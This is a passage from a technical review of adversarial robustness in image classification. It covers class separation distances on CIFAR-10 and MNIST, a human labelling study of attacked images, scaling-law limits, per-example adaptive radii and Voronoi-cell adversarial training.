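| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

SVHN and Restricted ImageNet needed cleaning first. One SVHN photograph appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another is mislabelled. The researchers removed three of the 73,257 SVHN training images. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two more images are very noisy.

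All the distances are more than twice the budget. For CIFAR-10, the budget could rise to 0.106, more than three times the usual one, before the balls around the closest pair of training images overlapped.

### A classifier that is both accurate and robust

If the classes are r-separated, a short proof shows that some classifier labels every member correctly and keeps that label throughout a ball of radius r. Yang and colleagues build it from the distance between an input x and the nearest member of each class:

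fᵢ(x) = dist(x, Xᵢ) / r

The classifier picks the class with the smallest value, which is simply the nearest class. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose x belongs to class y. Then f_y(x) = 0, because x is itself a member of that class. Every other class is at least 2r away, so its value is at least 2.
2. If an attacker moves x by at most r, its distance to any class changes by at most r. Each value therefore changes by at most 1.
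3. After the move, the value for y is at most 1 and every other value is at least 1, so y is still the nearest class. Two classes can tie only if the attacker moves x by the full r.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods and not from the data. To check that a neural network can represent such a classifier, they trained one on the test images as well as the training images. On CIFAR-10 it reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy at 0.031. The most robust network they trained without the test images had 84.7% clean and 52.3% robust accuracy.

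The proof requires the complete classes to be separated, but the measurements cover only collected images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that close pairs from different classes may exist but are too rare to appear in a test set.

One of their control experiments suggests that the measured separation has little to do with what the images show. When they assigned random labels to the CIFAR-10 images, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which they take as a sign that the real classes are better separated. But the average distance to the nearest differently labelled image hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476, and 0.125 is twice the distance that the proof requires for a budget of 0.031. The proof therefore also gives a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust on these images with random labels. CIFAR-10 images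 are far apart mainly because 50,000 images are very few for a space with 3,072 dimensions.

### What people saw in the attacked images

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 model that set a record, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255. It failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including 632 that it misclassified even without an attack.

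Three members of the research team labelled the attacked and original versions of all 2,629 images. They assigned each version one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They worked at their own pace, in batches of 100 over several days. OpenAI's GPT-4, which accepts images, served as a fourth rater for the attacked versions.

The human labellers' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. The published totals imply that the labellers gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images. GPT-4 gave the original label to 44%.

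Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. They chose this rule because a single rater might miss a class that was still present or guess it by luck, but confident answers were usually correct. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727, or 7.3% of the whole test set, were invalid.

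The invalid images fall into two kinds. For "deceptive" images, 39% of the total, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs that the originals plainly lacked. The remaining "ambiguous" images showed no clear object.

Only the deceptive images show a change from one true class to another. For each of them, the class-change distance, epsilon*(x), is at most 8/255, and the model's answer, though counted as an error, matches the one people give. An ambiguous image has lost its old class without gaining a new one, so neither the old label nor the model's answer is correct. About 284 images, or 2.8% of the test set, are deceptive. The paper's summary gives a much higher figure for invalid data, "roughly 10%", which is based on how often people erred.

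The raters are the weakest part of this evidence. Only three people rated the images. All were from the team that ran the study, and they knew that every image had fooled the model. They had to choose one of ten classes even when they saw nothing recognisable. GPT-4's vote could also decide whether an image was valid, and in a preliminary test its accuracy rose by about 5% when the prompt warned of attacks. Some images were probably unclear before the attack, as CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide and leave few details to identify an animal. If the 25% drop is in percentage points, the people misread about 11% of the originals. In that case, the attack did not cause every invalid image.

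Other features of the study make the count too low. AutoAttack searches for images that the model misclassifies, not images that people would relabel. An attack designed to change people's labels might change the class of many more images. No one checked the balls around the 7,371 images on which the model withstood the attack. Some of these balls may contain images of another class that the model still gives the original label, as the robust MNIST models did, and the benchmark counts these errors as successes.

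One informal observation comes from outside the team. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture at which the audience saw images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, altered by at most 8/255. Given a short list of classes, the audience agreed with the attacker's target label. A short list makes agreement easier, and the note doesn't report the number of people or images.

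### The corrected scores

To estimate human accuracy on the whole benchmark, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right. Combining this with people's average accuracy on the other 2,629 images gives 90.46%. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 85.31%.

They then proposed dropping the invalid images from the benchmark:

| Who labels the images | All 10,000 images | 9,273 images without the invalid ones |
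|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Model's correct answers plus the average person's on the rest | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The model has 7,371 correct answers in both columns, so its score rises only because the total is smaller. The second row stays below 100% because people also misread about 17% of the valid images that the model got wrong. They were right on about 14% of the invalid ones, not much above the 10% expected from guessing.

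Dropping images is a crude correction. The raters examined only images on which this model had failed, so the correction could not lower its score. If other researchers dropped the same images, their results would favour this model over others that fail on different images. Dropping an image also removes every other perturbation of it from the test, including those that keep the true class. A smaller budget for that image would remove the perturbations that change the class and keep some of the harmless ones. Bartoldson and colleagues also call for a new kind of attack that produces only valid images, but do not build one.

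### A predicted limit near 90%

The human study was meant to explain another result in the same paper. Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 models of different sizes on different amounts of artificially generated CIFAR-10 images, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss under attack. For training images as good as real ones, it is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but the 0.48 remains. A second fit converts loss to robust accuracy:

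robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

A loss of 0.48 gives 89.8%, very close to human performance of 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues take this as evidence that invalid images set the limit. They estimate that reaching human performance through scaling alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors then in use, which makes it impractical.

The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. A more complex formula in the same paper has a remaining loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which by the same conversion gives 86.8%. Both formulas extrapolate far beyond the best model, which had not reached 74%. The predicted limit is also for a network that the attacker targets directly, while the human figure comes from people looking at images designed to fool a network. Bartoldson and colleagues note that people might do worse if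 an attack targeted them.

### How both results can be true

If an attack within 8/255 turns a test photograph of a horse into a picture of a dog, the altered picture is still at least 0.189 from every dog in the training set. This is because the original photograph is at least 0.220 from every training image of a dog, according to measurements by Yang and colleagues, and the attack moves it by at most 0.031. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest image in its collection, which includes the original photograph, will therefore label the altered picture "horse", although people will label it "dog".

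The proof is correct, but it assumes that the classes are separated, which fails at a radius of 0.031 if each class includes every image that people would recognise as belonging to it. The altered picture then belongs to the dog class, so an image of a horse and an image of a dog lie within 0.031 of each other. As on MNIST, the distance to the nearest collected image of another class is only an upper bound on the class-change distance.

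A robustness benchmark scores models on altered pictures like this one, so its scores are meaningful only if those pictures are labelled correctly. This is true even if the proof doesn't cover them. The proof is about the distribution of natural images, and it can fairly be read as excluding a picture that nobody would ever photograph.

The human limit of about 90% applies to a model that labels images as people do. The network that Yang and colleagues trained on the test images had 99.99% robust accuracy at nearly the same budget, although Bartoldson and colleagues write that perfect robustness is impossible. It could score so high because the benchmark counts the original label as correct everywhere in the ball, even where people see something else. A future model that scored well above 90% on the standard benchmark would probably be keeping the original label despite changes that people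 notice.

### Why attacks on robust models resemble another class

An ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that help predict the label but people do not notice. An attacker can change its prediction by altering these patterns without visibly changing the picture. Adversarial training discourages the model from using them, because the attacker keeps changing them during training while the label stays fixed. To fool the resulting model, an attacker has to alter the stronger features it still uses. People also rely on many of these, such as edges, textures and patches of colour.

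The CIFAR-10 images fit this explanation. Bartoldson and colleagues found altered edges, textures and colours in important parts of the images, and one rater commented that the attack seemed to change an image's meaning or blur part of the object into the background.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran a more direct test in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, comparing attacks on ordinary and robust versions of the same network. They used larger photographs, 224 × 224 pixels, of the nine animal classes in Restricted ImageNet. One version had ordinary training, and three had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They attacked each version with PGD, using L2 budgets of up to 30 for most of the comparisons. The 119 online raters saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of the nine classes.

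Attacks on the ordinary network barely affected people's answers. Attacks on the network trained with a budget of 3 affected them strongly, and at an attack budget of 30, about 90% of answers differed from the original class. When the attacker aimed for a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Attacks on networks trained with budgets of 1 or 10 affected people's answers less than attacks on the network trained with a budget of 3.

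The short viewing time does not explain the result, because the effect was about the same for times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds. People were still harder to fool than networks. Changing their answers as often as a second robust network's took perturbations about twice as large.

As a control, Gaziv and colleagues moved each photograph towards a randomly chosen real photograph of the target class, instead of following a network's gradient, within the same budget. This had no effect on people's answers. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2, so a step of 30 covers less than a quarter of the distance. Yet a step of the same length in a direction found by the robust network often produced a picture that people assigned to the target class. Such a picture was not in the dataset, and it was much closer to the original than a typical dataset photograph is.

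However, the budget of 30 is much larger than those in standard benchmarks. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255, the usual ImageNet limit, gives a perturbation with an L2 length of only about 6. The experiment therefore confirms that attacks on robust models can change the class people see at high resolution, but not that they can do so within the ImageNet benchmark's budget. Gaziv and colleagues also found that networks trained against L-infinity attacks were significantly less effective at steering people towards a chosen class. The CIFAR-10 record model was trained this way, so the L2 results may overstate how readily attacks on such models fool people.

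### Robust models do not share people's boundaries

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, reported evidence against substituting a robust model for human labels when setting budgets, even if attacks on robust models can also fool people. They took four ImageNet models with adversarial training at 4/255 and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the models assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes with no time limit, with ten judging each picture.

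On pictures designed to make two models disagree, each model agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The pictures were not simply unclear, since the majority answer of the other raters matched a person's answer about 86% of the time. The models' agreement with people stayed near 50% even on pictures that all ten raters classified the same way.

The two models in a pair always give opposite answers, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other, and the average over all four models had to be near 50%. An individual model could still have scored much higher, with its rivals scoring lower, as Reznik and colleagues point out. In their simulations, a model with human-like boundaries scored about 86% to 88%, but none of the four models they tested stood out.

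A comparison with 17 other robust models avoids this problem, because none of them was used to make the pictures. Their labels matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time on average, while two people's labels matched 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not match people's labels measurably more often.

Most of this is compatible with the earlier experiments. Adversarial training constrains a model only inside the balls around training images, and the generator could produce pictures far outside them. Following a robust model's gradient may lead to a picture that people recognise as another class, even though the model's prediction and people's judgement change at different points along the way. A method that treats a robust model's boundary as the true boundary would still set some budgets too large and others too small.

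### The benchmark since 2024

In April 2026, the model by Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255, with the uncorrected score of 73.71%. The second-place model, which adds a processing step to the same network, scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but a further attack reduced this to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a result above the official record. Its vision transformer, a different type of network, reached 74.97% against AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy, but the leaderboard did not list it.

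No major CIFAR-10 benchmark appears to have adopted the proposal to remove invalid images. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares the clean accuracy of robust and ordinary models, also reports AutoAttack results at the fixed budget of 8/255.

Researchers more often check labels with people when an attack has no norm limit, because there is then no budget meant to preserve the true class. *SCOOTER* (2025) is a framework for having people evaluate such attacks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with geometric patterns and had six people label them. The people averaged over 93% accuracy even with the heaviest patterns, so most of the altered photographs had kept their class. A similar check of a norm-bounded benchmark would take more work, because the attack produces different images for each new model.

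Removing images from a test set would not change training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse after the attack they used in training, ten-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack. People may see a horse, a dog or something in between, but adversarial training would still label it a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images from training too, but they did not measure how common the images are.

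## A radius set by the nearest example of another class

Each training example's budget can be set to a fraction of its distance to the nearest example of another class. This requires no trained model and no human labels for altered images. Chowdhury and Urner (2021) supplied the theory behind this idea in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*. They argue that a model should have to keep its answer around an input only as far as the best possible classifier does, so changing its answer after a small perturbation is not a mistake if the best possible classifier changes its answer too.

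The Bayes classifier gives each input its most probable class, so no classifier has higher clean accuracy. Nobody can compute it for photographs, because that would require the probability of every image and label. The labels of inputs that never occur do not affect accuracy. Chowdhury and Urner, who consider only two classes, give such an input the label of the class that occurs nearer to it.

### How large a fixed radius can safely be

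Before giving up on a single radius, Chowdhury and Urner ask how large it may be. Their answer uses the margin rate, a function of the radius r:

Φ(r) = the probability that an input lies less than r from a point to which the Bayes classifier gives a different label

In the earlier example of two overlapping bell curves, about 5% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary, so Φ(0.1) is about 0.05. The margin rate falls towards zero as r shrinks. If it reaches zero at some positive r, there is a gap between the classes.

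Their theorem says that a radius r is safe, up to a tolerance t, if Φ(r) is at most t. The proof compares two kinds of error:

1. A classifier's robust error is never lower than its clean error, and its clean error is never lower than that of the Bayes classifier. Call the Bayes classifier's clean error b.
2. An attack can add errors for the Bayes classifier only on inputs within r of its boundary, which make up at most a share t of the data. Its robust error is therefore at most b + t.
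3. The most robust classifier does at least as well, so its robust error is also at most b + t. By step 1, so is its clean error.

With a tolerance of 1%, choosing the most robust classifier lowers clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. If every input has only one possible label, b is zero, and the most robust and most accurate classifiers disagree on at most 1% of inputs.

Chowdhury and Urner warn that a radius slightly above the safe value can make the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half the probability mass. Their example has only two inputs, which are equally likely and belong to different classes. If the inputs are at 0 and 1 on a line and the radius is more than 1, each ball contains the other input, so a classifier that labels both correctly has a robust error of 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong about one input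 but correct throughout the other's ball, so its robust error is 50%. No classifier does better, so the most robust one mislabels half the data.

The safe radius in this example is 0.5, half the distance between the inputs. At a radius between 0.5 and 1, the most robust classifier may be wrong about an input, but it doesn't have to be. The balls overlap, so no classifier can be robust at both inputs. A classifier that labels both inputs correctly and is robust at only one has a robust error of 50%, the same as the constant classifier, so robust error alone doesn't favor the accurate one. The most robust classifier must be wrong about an input only when the radius is above 1, twice the safe radius.

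Noisy labels can cause the same disagreement at a safe radius. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over two side-by-side rectangles with a wide gap between them, each running from −1 to 1 in height. Inputs in the upper half belong to class 1 with probability 51%, and those in the lower half with probability 49%. The Bayes classifier separates upper from lower and is wrong 49% of the time. At radius r its robust error is 0.49 + 0.51r, because a share r of the inputs lies within r of its boundary. A classifier that separates the left rectangle from the right one is wrong 50% of the time, but its boundary runs through the empty gap, so small attacks add no errors. The left-right classifier is therefore more robust once r exceeds about 0.02. The two classifiers' clean errors differ by one percentage point, as the theorem requires, but they disagree on half of all inputs.

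### How far a fixed budget moves the boundary

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, measure the damage as the distance between the Bayes boundary and the boundary of the most robust classifier under a fixed budget. They assume that the two classes overlap, so that inputs occur right up to the boundary. They prove that this distance is at most a constant times epsilon if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times the square root of epsilon if it has corners. The constants depend on the data. The difference matters for small budgets, since the square root of epsilon is 0.1 when epsilon is 0.01.

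The boundary moves because every input within epsilon of it counts as an error. A shorter boundary has fewer inputs near it, so the most robust classifier rounds off the boundary's corners. In a simplified calculation, Morris and colleagues replace the tip of a right-angled corner with an arc of radius r. Shortening the boundary this way removes errors in proportion to epsilon times r. It also adds errors in proportion to r³, because the classifier now mislabels a small area where one class is only slightly more probable than the other. The two effects balance when r is proportional to the square root of epsilon.

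A smooth boundary moves less. If the Bayes classifier assigns one class to a disc of radius 1, shrinking the disc by r has a benefit of about 2π · epsilon · r and a penalty of about πr², so the best shrinkage is about epsilon. These displacements occur even with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier's shape. They follow from requiring the same radius at every input, including those almost on the boundary.

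### A radius for each example

Chowdhury and Urner's adaptive robust loss removes this demand. For an input x with label y, a model's loss is 1 in either of two cases and 0 otherwise:

- The model gives x a label other than y.
- The model changes its answer somewhere inside the largest ball around x on which the Bayes classifier gives a constant answer.

The required radius shrinks to zero as x approaches the Bayes boundary. The Bayes classifier always satisfies the second condition, so its adaptive robust loss equals its clean error. The most accurate classifier is therefore also the most robust.

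Since nobody knows the Bayes classifier, Chowdhury and Urner replace it with distances in the training set. Example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, gets a ball of radius

rᵢ = c × min { ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ : yⱼ ≠ yᵢ }

where c is a constant that the user chooses. The empirical adaptive robust loss is the share of training examples for which the model fails to give the label yᵢ to the whole ball.

If c is at most 1/2, balls with different labels cannot overlap, so the rule never assigns two labels to the same point. When two examples of different classes are a distance D apart, each one's nearest example of another class is at most D away. Each radius is therefore at most D/2, and the two radii add up to at most D. A larger c may also avoid conflicts in some datasets, but it is not guaranteed to.

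Chowdhury and Urner illustrate the benefit with four points in a plane, whose class depends on whether the second coordinate reaches 1:

| Example | Second coordinate reaches 1 | Distance to nearest example of the other class | Radius at c = 1/2 | Largest safe fixed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.9) | no | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 1.1) | yes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.9) | no | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
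| (1, 2) | yes | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |

The narrow gap on the left limits the fixed radius to 0.1 everywhere. A horizontal boundary at height 1 satisfies this radius but passes only 0.1 above the point (1, 0.9), despite the wide gap on the right. At c = 1/2, the adaptive radii require the boundary to rise to 1.45 at x = 1, halfway between the two points. No straight line satisfies all the adaptive radii at that value of c, but the line through (−1, 1) and (1, 1.45) does at c = 0.48.

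Whether the raised boundary is better depends on the true boundary, which the four examples do not determine. If the true class changes at height 1 everywhere, the class-change distance of (1, 0.9) is 0.1, and a radius of 0.55 is more than five times too large. The horizontal line is then the perfect classifier, but the adaptive loss still counts an error at (1, 0.9). Chowdhury and Urner avoid this problem by assuming that only the four points ever occur, so that no label in the gap can be wrong, but an attacker can create inputs there.

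### Training with the adaptive radii

To train a model with these radii, Chowdhury and Urner draw random points from each example's ball, give them the example's label and add them to the training set. They prove that this does no harm in one simple case, where every input has only one possible label and c is 1/2. In that case, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest point in the enlarged training set approaches perfect clean accuracy as the data grows. The number of examples the theorem requires grows like (3√d / r)^d, where d is the number of dimensions and r is a safe radius. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, a radius of 1 gives a number with more than 6,000 digits.

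Their experiments used small networks and much simpler data. They generated five two-dimensional datasets with 1,000 training examples each, in which the gap between the classes varies from place to place. They added four random points per example and compared adaptive radii with a range of fixed ones. The adaptive radii used c = 2/3, which is outside the range that rules out conflicting balls.

On a dataset of wavy lines, the network trained with adaptive radii had a clean error of 3.8%, compared with 7.1% for the best fixed radius and 10.4% for training without added points. The adaptive network had the lowest clean error, alone or tied, on four of the five datasets and was within 0.1 percentage points of the lowest on the other. It also had the lowest adaptive robust loss on four datasets, but on a dataset of circles its loss was 0.25, compared with 0.18 for a fixed radius.

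On each of six small real datasets, including medical records and measurements of banknotes, the adaptive network had the lowest clean error or tied for it. It won outright on three, each time by a single test example, judging by the percentages. Its adaptive robust loss was the lowest on only two of the six. Its main practical advantage is that the user does not have to search for a good fixed radius on every new dataset. Chowdhury and Urner estimated robustness by testing ten random points in each ball, so the results do not show how well the networks would withstand an attacker who looks for the worst point. The expanded version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022), keeps the definition and the guarantee for nearest-neighbour classification.

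### The most robust classifier that keeps its accuracy

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) independently arrived at nearly the same ideal in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*. Their neighbourhood-preserving classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier on every input that can occur. It gives any other input the Bayes classifier's label for the nearest input that can occur.

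The shape of the allowed region can depend on the data. The region around an input x contains every point that is closer to x than to any possible input that belongs to the other class or is equally likely to belong to either. In the four-point example, the region around (1, 0.9) stops halfway to (1, 2) but extends downwards without limit, because no point of the other class lies in that direction. A separate line of work builds regions of this kind from the training examples.

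Two theorems describe this classifier's accuracy and robustness. First, even if an attacker may move each input anywhere in its region, the classifier labels as many inputs correctly as the Bayes classifier does without any attack. This is because the attacked point stays closer to x than to anything of the other class, so the nearest possible input still has the class of x. Second, no classifier can match this accuracy with larger regions around every input. A classifier that matches it can have larger regions around some inputs only if it has smaller regions around others.

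Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri then ask which familiar methods approach this classifier as the training set grows. They study non-parametric methods, which classify an input directly from the training examples around it:

- **Nearest neighbours:** The method takes a vote among the k nearest training examples. It converges if k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples n but more slowly than n itself. If k grows no faster than the logarithm, convergence can fail.
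- **Kernel classifiers:** These weight every training example by its distance. They converge if the weights fall off fast enough, as they do with a bell curve, and if the width of the curve shrinks slowly enough as data accumulates.
- **Histograms:** These divide the space into cells and take a vote in each cell. They can reach the best clean accuracy without converging to the neighbourhood-preserving classifier, because a cell that never contains data has no meaningful label, even if it lies right next to one class.

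Letting only a few neighbors vote can be enough for clean accuracy but not for robustness, because a robust classifier has to be right at every point in a region. When few neighbors vote and the labels are noisy, the region is likely to contain a point where most of the nearby labels are wrong, and an attacker needs only one such point.

In an experiment with circles of different sizes and 20% label noise, a kernel classifier with exponentially decreasing weights behaved as predicted. The test regions reached at most a third of the way to the other class, instead of half. As the training set grew, the share of test points that the classifier labelled correctly throughout their regions approached the ideal of 80%. A kernel whose weights fall off more slowly had good clean accuracy but poor robustness, which worsened as the regions grew. Each measurement used only three trials of 20 test points.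 The experiment was possible because Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri had designed the data and knew where each class could occur.

### The rule applied to images

For photographs, someone has to decide which images "can occur". If these include every picture that people would recognise, the regions end where the true class changes. If they include only pictures that a camera might plausibly take, then even with more data the ideal classifier can keep the old label for an attacked photograph in which people now see something else, as in the earlier example of the horse and the dog.

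In practice, the radius has to be computed from a training set, and on CIFAR-10 this makes it far too large. The closest pair of training images from different classes is 0.212 apart in L-infinity distance. With c = 1/2, every image therefore gets a radius of at least 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the standard budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people already assign some test images to a new class at 8/255, and the rule would not reduce the budget for any of them. The average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label is 0.479, which gives an average radius of about 61/255.

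The radius can also be too large on MNIST. The smallest distance between two digits of different classes is 0.737, so each digit gets a radius of at least half that, about 0.37. But one person altering digits by hand changed the class of about a quarter of them within 0.3 and of nearly all within 0.4.

A smaller c would lower the budgets but would not make them follow the true boundary. At c = 0.148, the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images gets a budget of 8/255, and the average image gets about 18/255. Reducing c further would shrink every radius in the same proportion, including those of images that would keep their class under a much larger perturbation. The approach would still be useful if people most easily relabel the images that have close neighbours in another class, but none of these studies tested this.

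The average distance to the nearest differently labelled image barely changed when Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels. The rule would therefore assign almost the same average radius with random labels as with the real ones, which is some reason to doubt it.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides a likely explanation. For 81.77% of CIFAR-10 test images, the nearest training image in L-infinity distance belonged to a different class. The paper's table labels this figure as accuracy, but its text describes it as an error rate. Only the error rate is plausible, because the same column gives 95.47% for CIFAR-100, which is harder. For most images, then, the nearest example of another class is also the nearest example of any class. Its distance depends more on how many images have similar pixel values than on how much the picture would have to change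 to show something else.

Park and colleagues conclude that separation between classes is not enough for accurate classification, because images of the same class can be much farther apart than images of different classes. Some CIFAR-10 images of the same class are 1.0 apart, the largest possible L-infinity distance. This also limits how useful the convergence results are for real images. Nearest-neighbour methods approach the ideal classifier as the amount of data grows without limit, but with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, copying the label of the nearest one is correct only about 18% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

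The rule guarantees that training never assigns two labels to the same point. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 this adds nothing, because balls of different classes do not overlap at that budget. The guarantee is more useful for data with few dimensions and many examples, where the gap between the collected classes is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the true classes. Theoretical work on images still relies on the measured separation between classes. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) assumes well-separated classes and supports the assumption by comparing CIFAR-10's minimum separation of 0.21 with the budget of 8/255.

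### Half the separation as a training budget

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, tested whether the separation distance is a good guide for training. They used one fixed radius for all images, equal to half the smallest separation, which is the lowest radius that the adaptive rule would give at c = 1/2. They added random noise within various limits to the training images and measured accuracy on clean and noisy test images. Each CIFAR-10 figure is an average over 20 training runs:

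| Largest noise in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with test noise up to 0.106 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 59.3% |
| 0.02 | 91.9% | 67.5% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | 83.8% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| 0.106 (half the separation) | 86.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% |

The highest accuracy in the experiment, 91.96%, came from training with noise of up to 0.02 and testing with noise of up to 0.01. The best training limit was less than a fifth of 0.106, the value based on separation. Its advantage in clean accuracy over training without noise was not statistically significant, but the loss of more than five points at 0.106 is much larger than the uncertainty in the averages. Siedel and colleagues saw no sudden change in accuracy around 0.106 and concluded that they could not use the separation distance to find the best training noise.

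On a two-dimensional dataset, half the smallest separation between classes was 0.004, but training with noise of up to 0.007 worked best and cut the clean error from 0.47% to 0.22%. Siedel and colleagues suggest that most points are much farther from the other class than the closest pair are from each other. If so, a single radius based on the closest pair is too small for most of the data, a problem that individual radii are meant to address.

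Wrong labels probably explain little of the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Random noise rarely turns one object into another, and the network trained with noise of up to 0.106 (27/255) still recognised 88% of the test images when they had the same level of noise. An attacker with that budget could choose the most harmful direction, so adversarial training at 27/255 would probably reduce clean accuracy more than this noise did. Even at 8/255, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had about eight points less clean accuracy than an ordinary one.

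## Allowed regions that depend on direction: Voronoi cells and projected displacement

A ball has the same radius in every direction, so the nearest part of the true boundary limits how far it extends in all of them, even if each example has its own radius. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a ball around the input at −0.02 can extend left only to −0.04 before its right side enters class B, although an attacker could move the input to −10 without changing its class. To include such changes, the allowed region has to extend further in some directions than in others.

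### Cells in place of balls

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, replaced the ball around each training input x with a region based on the other training examples:

cell(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − z‖ for every training example z of another class }

An attacker may move x to any point that is at least as close to x's original position as to any training example of another class. Geometers call such a region a Voronoi cell. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell formally define the cell by comparing x with all other training examples, but their training program uses only those of other classes, since moving x towards examples of its own class does no harm.

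In L2 distance, a flat wall lies halfway between x and each training example of another class, at right angles to the line joining them. The cell is everything on x's side of all the walls. It is narrow towards nearby examples of other classes and may extend without limit where there are none. The ideal regions that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri defined have the same kind of shape, but they depend on every input that can occur, not only on the training set.

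This difference matters near the true boundary. Suppose the input is at −0.02 and the nearest class B example is at +0.20. The cell's wall is then at +0.09. The cell correctly includes everything to the left of 0, but it also includes the stretch from 0 to +0.09, which is class B.

A cell also always contains the ball whose radius is half the distance to the nearest example of another class. If that example is a distance D away, an input moved by less than D/2 is still more than D/2 from it, and so remains closer to its starting point. On CIFAR-10, even the smallest such ball has a radius more than three times the standard 8/255. Cells therefore allow harmless changes that a ball leaves out, but they do not exclude any of the attacked photographs that people relabelled at 8/255.

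### Why balls leave gaps between examples

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prefer Voronoi cells for a different reason. They assume that the inputs of each class lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and that a robust classifier should be right everywhere within epsilon of that surface. Balls around the training examples cover only part of this region.

Their main example has two parallel flat surfaces, one for each class, a distance of 2 apart. The best boundary is halfway between them, so the largest safe ball has a radius of 1. Let s be the greatest distance from any point on a surface to the nearest training example on it. An attacker moves a point off its surface by epsilon, towards the other one:

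1. By Pythagoras, the moved point is at most √(epsilon² + s²) from a training example of its own class.
2. To guarantee that it lies in a ball of radius 1, s must be at most √(1 − epsilon²).
3. The moved point is at least 2 − epsilon from any example of the other class. To guarantee that an example of its own class is at least as close, s must be at most 2√(1 − epsilon).

At an epsilon of 0.5, the furthest points can be up to 1.41 from the examples when the allowed regions are cells, but only 0.87 when they are balls. Balls therefore need roughly 2.7 times as many examples on a two-dimensional surface and about 135 times as many on a ten-dimensional one. The ratio grows exponentially with the surface's dimension.

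The share of the layer that balls cover also shrinks as the surrounding space gains dimensions. For a two-dimensional surface, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove an upper bound on this share that is inversely proportional to the number of extra dimensions, so the bound is 50 times lower with 500 extra dimensions than with 10.

These results assume that a model trained on balls might give any answer outside them. Real networks usually extend their answers smoothly, so the practical gap should be smaller. The argument also assumes that the true boundary between the classes lies halfway between them, which the training examples cannot confirm.

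### Training inside a cell

The training objective is the usual one, except that the attacker searches the cell instead of the ball. In L2 distance the cells are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a cell never leaves it. A program could therefore use PGD and return to the nearest point of the cell after each step, which requires solving a small optimisation problem. In other norms the cells may not be convex. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use a faster shortcut:

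1. For each training input x in a batch, find the m nearest examples in each other class. They set m to 10.
2. Starting from x, propose a step in the direction that raises the model's loss.
3. Check whether the proposed point is closer to any of these examples than to x.
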